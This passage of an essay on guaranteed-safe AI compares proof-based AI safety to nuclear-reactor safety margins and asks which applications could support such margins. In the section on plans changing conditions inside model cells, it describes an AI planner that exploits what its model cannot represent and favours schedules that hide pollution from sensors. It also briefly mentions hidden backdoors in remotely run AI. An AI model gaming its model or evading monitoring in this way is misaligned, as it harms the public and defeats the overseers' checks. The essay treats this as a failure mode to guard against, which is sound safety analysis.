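The strongest objections to margins concern cases that lack something a margin needs, such as a quantity with a limit. U.S. rules limit cladding temperature in a pipe break to 2,200 °F, so engineers can state how far a calculated temperature is from that limit. For harm in general, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causes. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Applying this definition requires scoring every outcome and choosing the default level, and no instrument measures either. They present the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that implementing it in a complex world model would be challenging.

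A multiplier is hard to apply to misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if it appears with the wrong caption, and the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. The modeller does not know which people to include, or what number to multiply by 1.4. Engineers could measure a substitute, such as the share of false sentences, but a system that optimizes that measure may still mislead people with true sentences. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that such substitutes tend to fail when they become targets.

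Statistical margins also require a sample of similar cases. Engineers test hundreds of rod bundles and apply the results to similar bundles. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from driving: if a car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That record supports the conclusion with only 63 percent confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure. For 95 percent confidence, the car would need to cover 3 million miles without a failure. They note that the estimate would no longer be valid if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars. They also expect powerful AI to create new situations by its own actions, so its past record would be a poor sample of the cases it will face.

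Some harms are too severe for a statistical bound, even when there is a population of cases to base it on. The AP1000's designers can accept that a very small number of rods may fail, because the plant has further barriers behind the cladding. A DNA synthesizer that filled 1 percent of requests for a dangerous virus would not be acceptable. Advocates of provable safety want proofs for this reason, but critics reply that engineers have only ever had estimates for complex physical systems.

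### Missing variables

A multiplier can enlarge only what the model already contains. If a factory emits a second pollutant that the model omits, the model's figure for it is zero, and multiplying that by 100 still gives zero. The loose plate at Fermi 1 and the Lean runtime in the zlib proof were missing variables of this kind.

Biology probably has many more variables that a model would leave out. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that about 40 percent of RNA remains unknown, and mentions a recent discovery that some RNA forms rectangles in the gut, with no known function. No model built before that discovery could have included this RNA as a variable, so no factor in the model could have covered its effects. A DNA sequence can also cause harm in several ways, for example as the genome of a virus or through insertion into a human cell,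 and a bound on one of these does not limit the others.

Critics of the approach have long pointed out that the necessary models do not exist. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single cell with an unusually small genome, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions is equally difficult. In 2024, Google researchers and their partners completed a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain that takes up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

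Defenders reply that physics at everyday energies is essentially complete, so models could in principle be sound abstractions of known laws. They also argue that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design hardware, software and infrastructure so that proofs are possible, just as programmers can write verifiable code even though no method can verify every program.

The reply about physics is weaker than it seems. People who agree on the fundamental laws still disagree about whether anyone could derive how water freezes from them without using observations of real water. Engineers usually fit the approximations at each level to measurements, as nuclear engineers did with the W-3 correlation. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

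The reply about design is much stronger, but it narrows the goal. A proof can show that a server does not leak its keys, because engineers can describe the server completely. It is much harder to prove that a program never harms any other system, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet, and the proof would need a model of that database.

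The physical machine may also differ from the one in the proof. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them. Reactor designers deal with the same problem by inspecting pellets and tubes and allowing for the deviations they find. An AI product that runs on a company's distant servers is harder to inspect, and the statistics used for manufacturing tolerances do not apply to a hidden backdoor.

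### A plan can change the shape inside the cell

Core design has a selection effect because designers choose the best of many predictions. An AI that searches for plans has the same problem, and its plans can also invalidate the margin by changing what happens inside the cell.

Suppose the gradient limit of 0.8 per kilometre came from years of measurements of ordinary traffic, which spreads pollution along the street. The AI then searches for a schedule that lowers the average, and finds one that halves total emissions by sending every lorry to a single 10-metre loading bay. The average falls from 1 to 0.5, and the old gradient limit gives a calculated peak of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If most of the pollution stays near the bay, the true peak could approach 50. This can happen without any harmful aim if the search prefers plans that score well in a model that cannot represent the loading bay.

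Sensors do not fully solve this problem. A 10-metre hot spot can lie between two sensors 250 metres apart, and a search that rewards low readings will tend to favour schedules that put pollution where no sensor can detect it.

A worst-case bound is more reliable than a statistical margin when a planner searches over many plans. If every permitted plan keeps the gradient below 0.8, the bound of 0.4 above the average holds no matter how many plans are searched. The gradient limit therefore has to be enforced as a rule rather than assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this approach for physics, where the specification would also require the system to stay within the domain in which the theories are accurate. For the street, the verifier would reject any schedule that concentrated traffic enough to break the gradient limit. The NRC's limits on control rod positions similarly constrain the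 power shape in a reactor.

The rule works only if the model can predict which plans would break it. A model with kilometre averages can't be used to check a limit on changes across a distance of 10 metres, so engineers would have to refine the model, restrict the AI to a few controls whose effects they had measured, or both.

### Which applications meet the conditions

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of problems that guaranteed safe AI might solve. The reactor cases suggest sorting these problems by whether a limit exists, whether we can bound the variation inside the model's cells, and whether the model might leave out important causes.

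| Application | Could a margin cover the gaps? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code; rewriting old software | Rarely needed | The model can represent the program exactly, and the gaps are in the runtime, hardware and specification |
| Managing a computing centre | For power and load | Break-ins do not scale with any average |
| Self-driving cars | On restricted routes | Distances and speeds have limits, but worst-case pedestrians can bring the car to a crawl |
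| Household robots | For speed and force | Mistakes such as giving somebody the wrong medicine have no comparable scale |
| Screening DNA orders | For known pathogens only | Nobody has a reliable measure of how harmful a new sequence is |
| Medical diagnosis | Statistically | Doctors can sample patients, but no model of the body supports a proof |
| Stabilizing the climate | Partly | Temperature has a scale, but there is only one planet to sample |

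A DNA screening machine can reject every order that matches a sequence on a list of known pathogens or differs from one in only a few places. A verifier can check this margin exactly, but the number of differing letters is a poor measure of how much the function differs. Many DNA sequences encode the same protein, so a sequence can lie outside the margin and still make the same toxin, while a single change can disable a toxin. A margin wide enough to catch every disguised version would also block many harmless orders.

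A world model could predict how a geoengineering plan would change the climate's average temperature, and past weather could help bound how much a region departs from the average. But the plan would also alter rainfall and winds, so the old regional pattern might no longer apply. Engineers could not test the plan on many similar planets first, and they might be unable to reverse it after detecting a problem.

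Ammann's list of possible applications includes the closest matches to a reactor, such as water treatment, industrial process control and power electronics. Such plants have limits in physical units, sensors that measure those quantities, and equipment that can move the plant to a safe state. An AI controller would act through a few valves or switches, so engineers could measure in advance how each one changes the pattern inside a cell.

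Engineers have no such basis for setting a multiplier for a general assistant that can write to anyone about anything. Its effects depend on the decisions of people whom the world model does not represent, and the harms range from a bad recipe to a stolen password. Engineers can still prove narrower properties of the surrounding software, such as that the assistant cannot send a payment without a person's approval, and those proofs would not need a margin.
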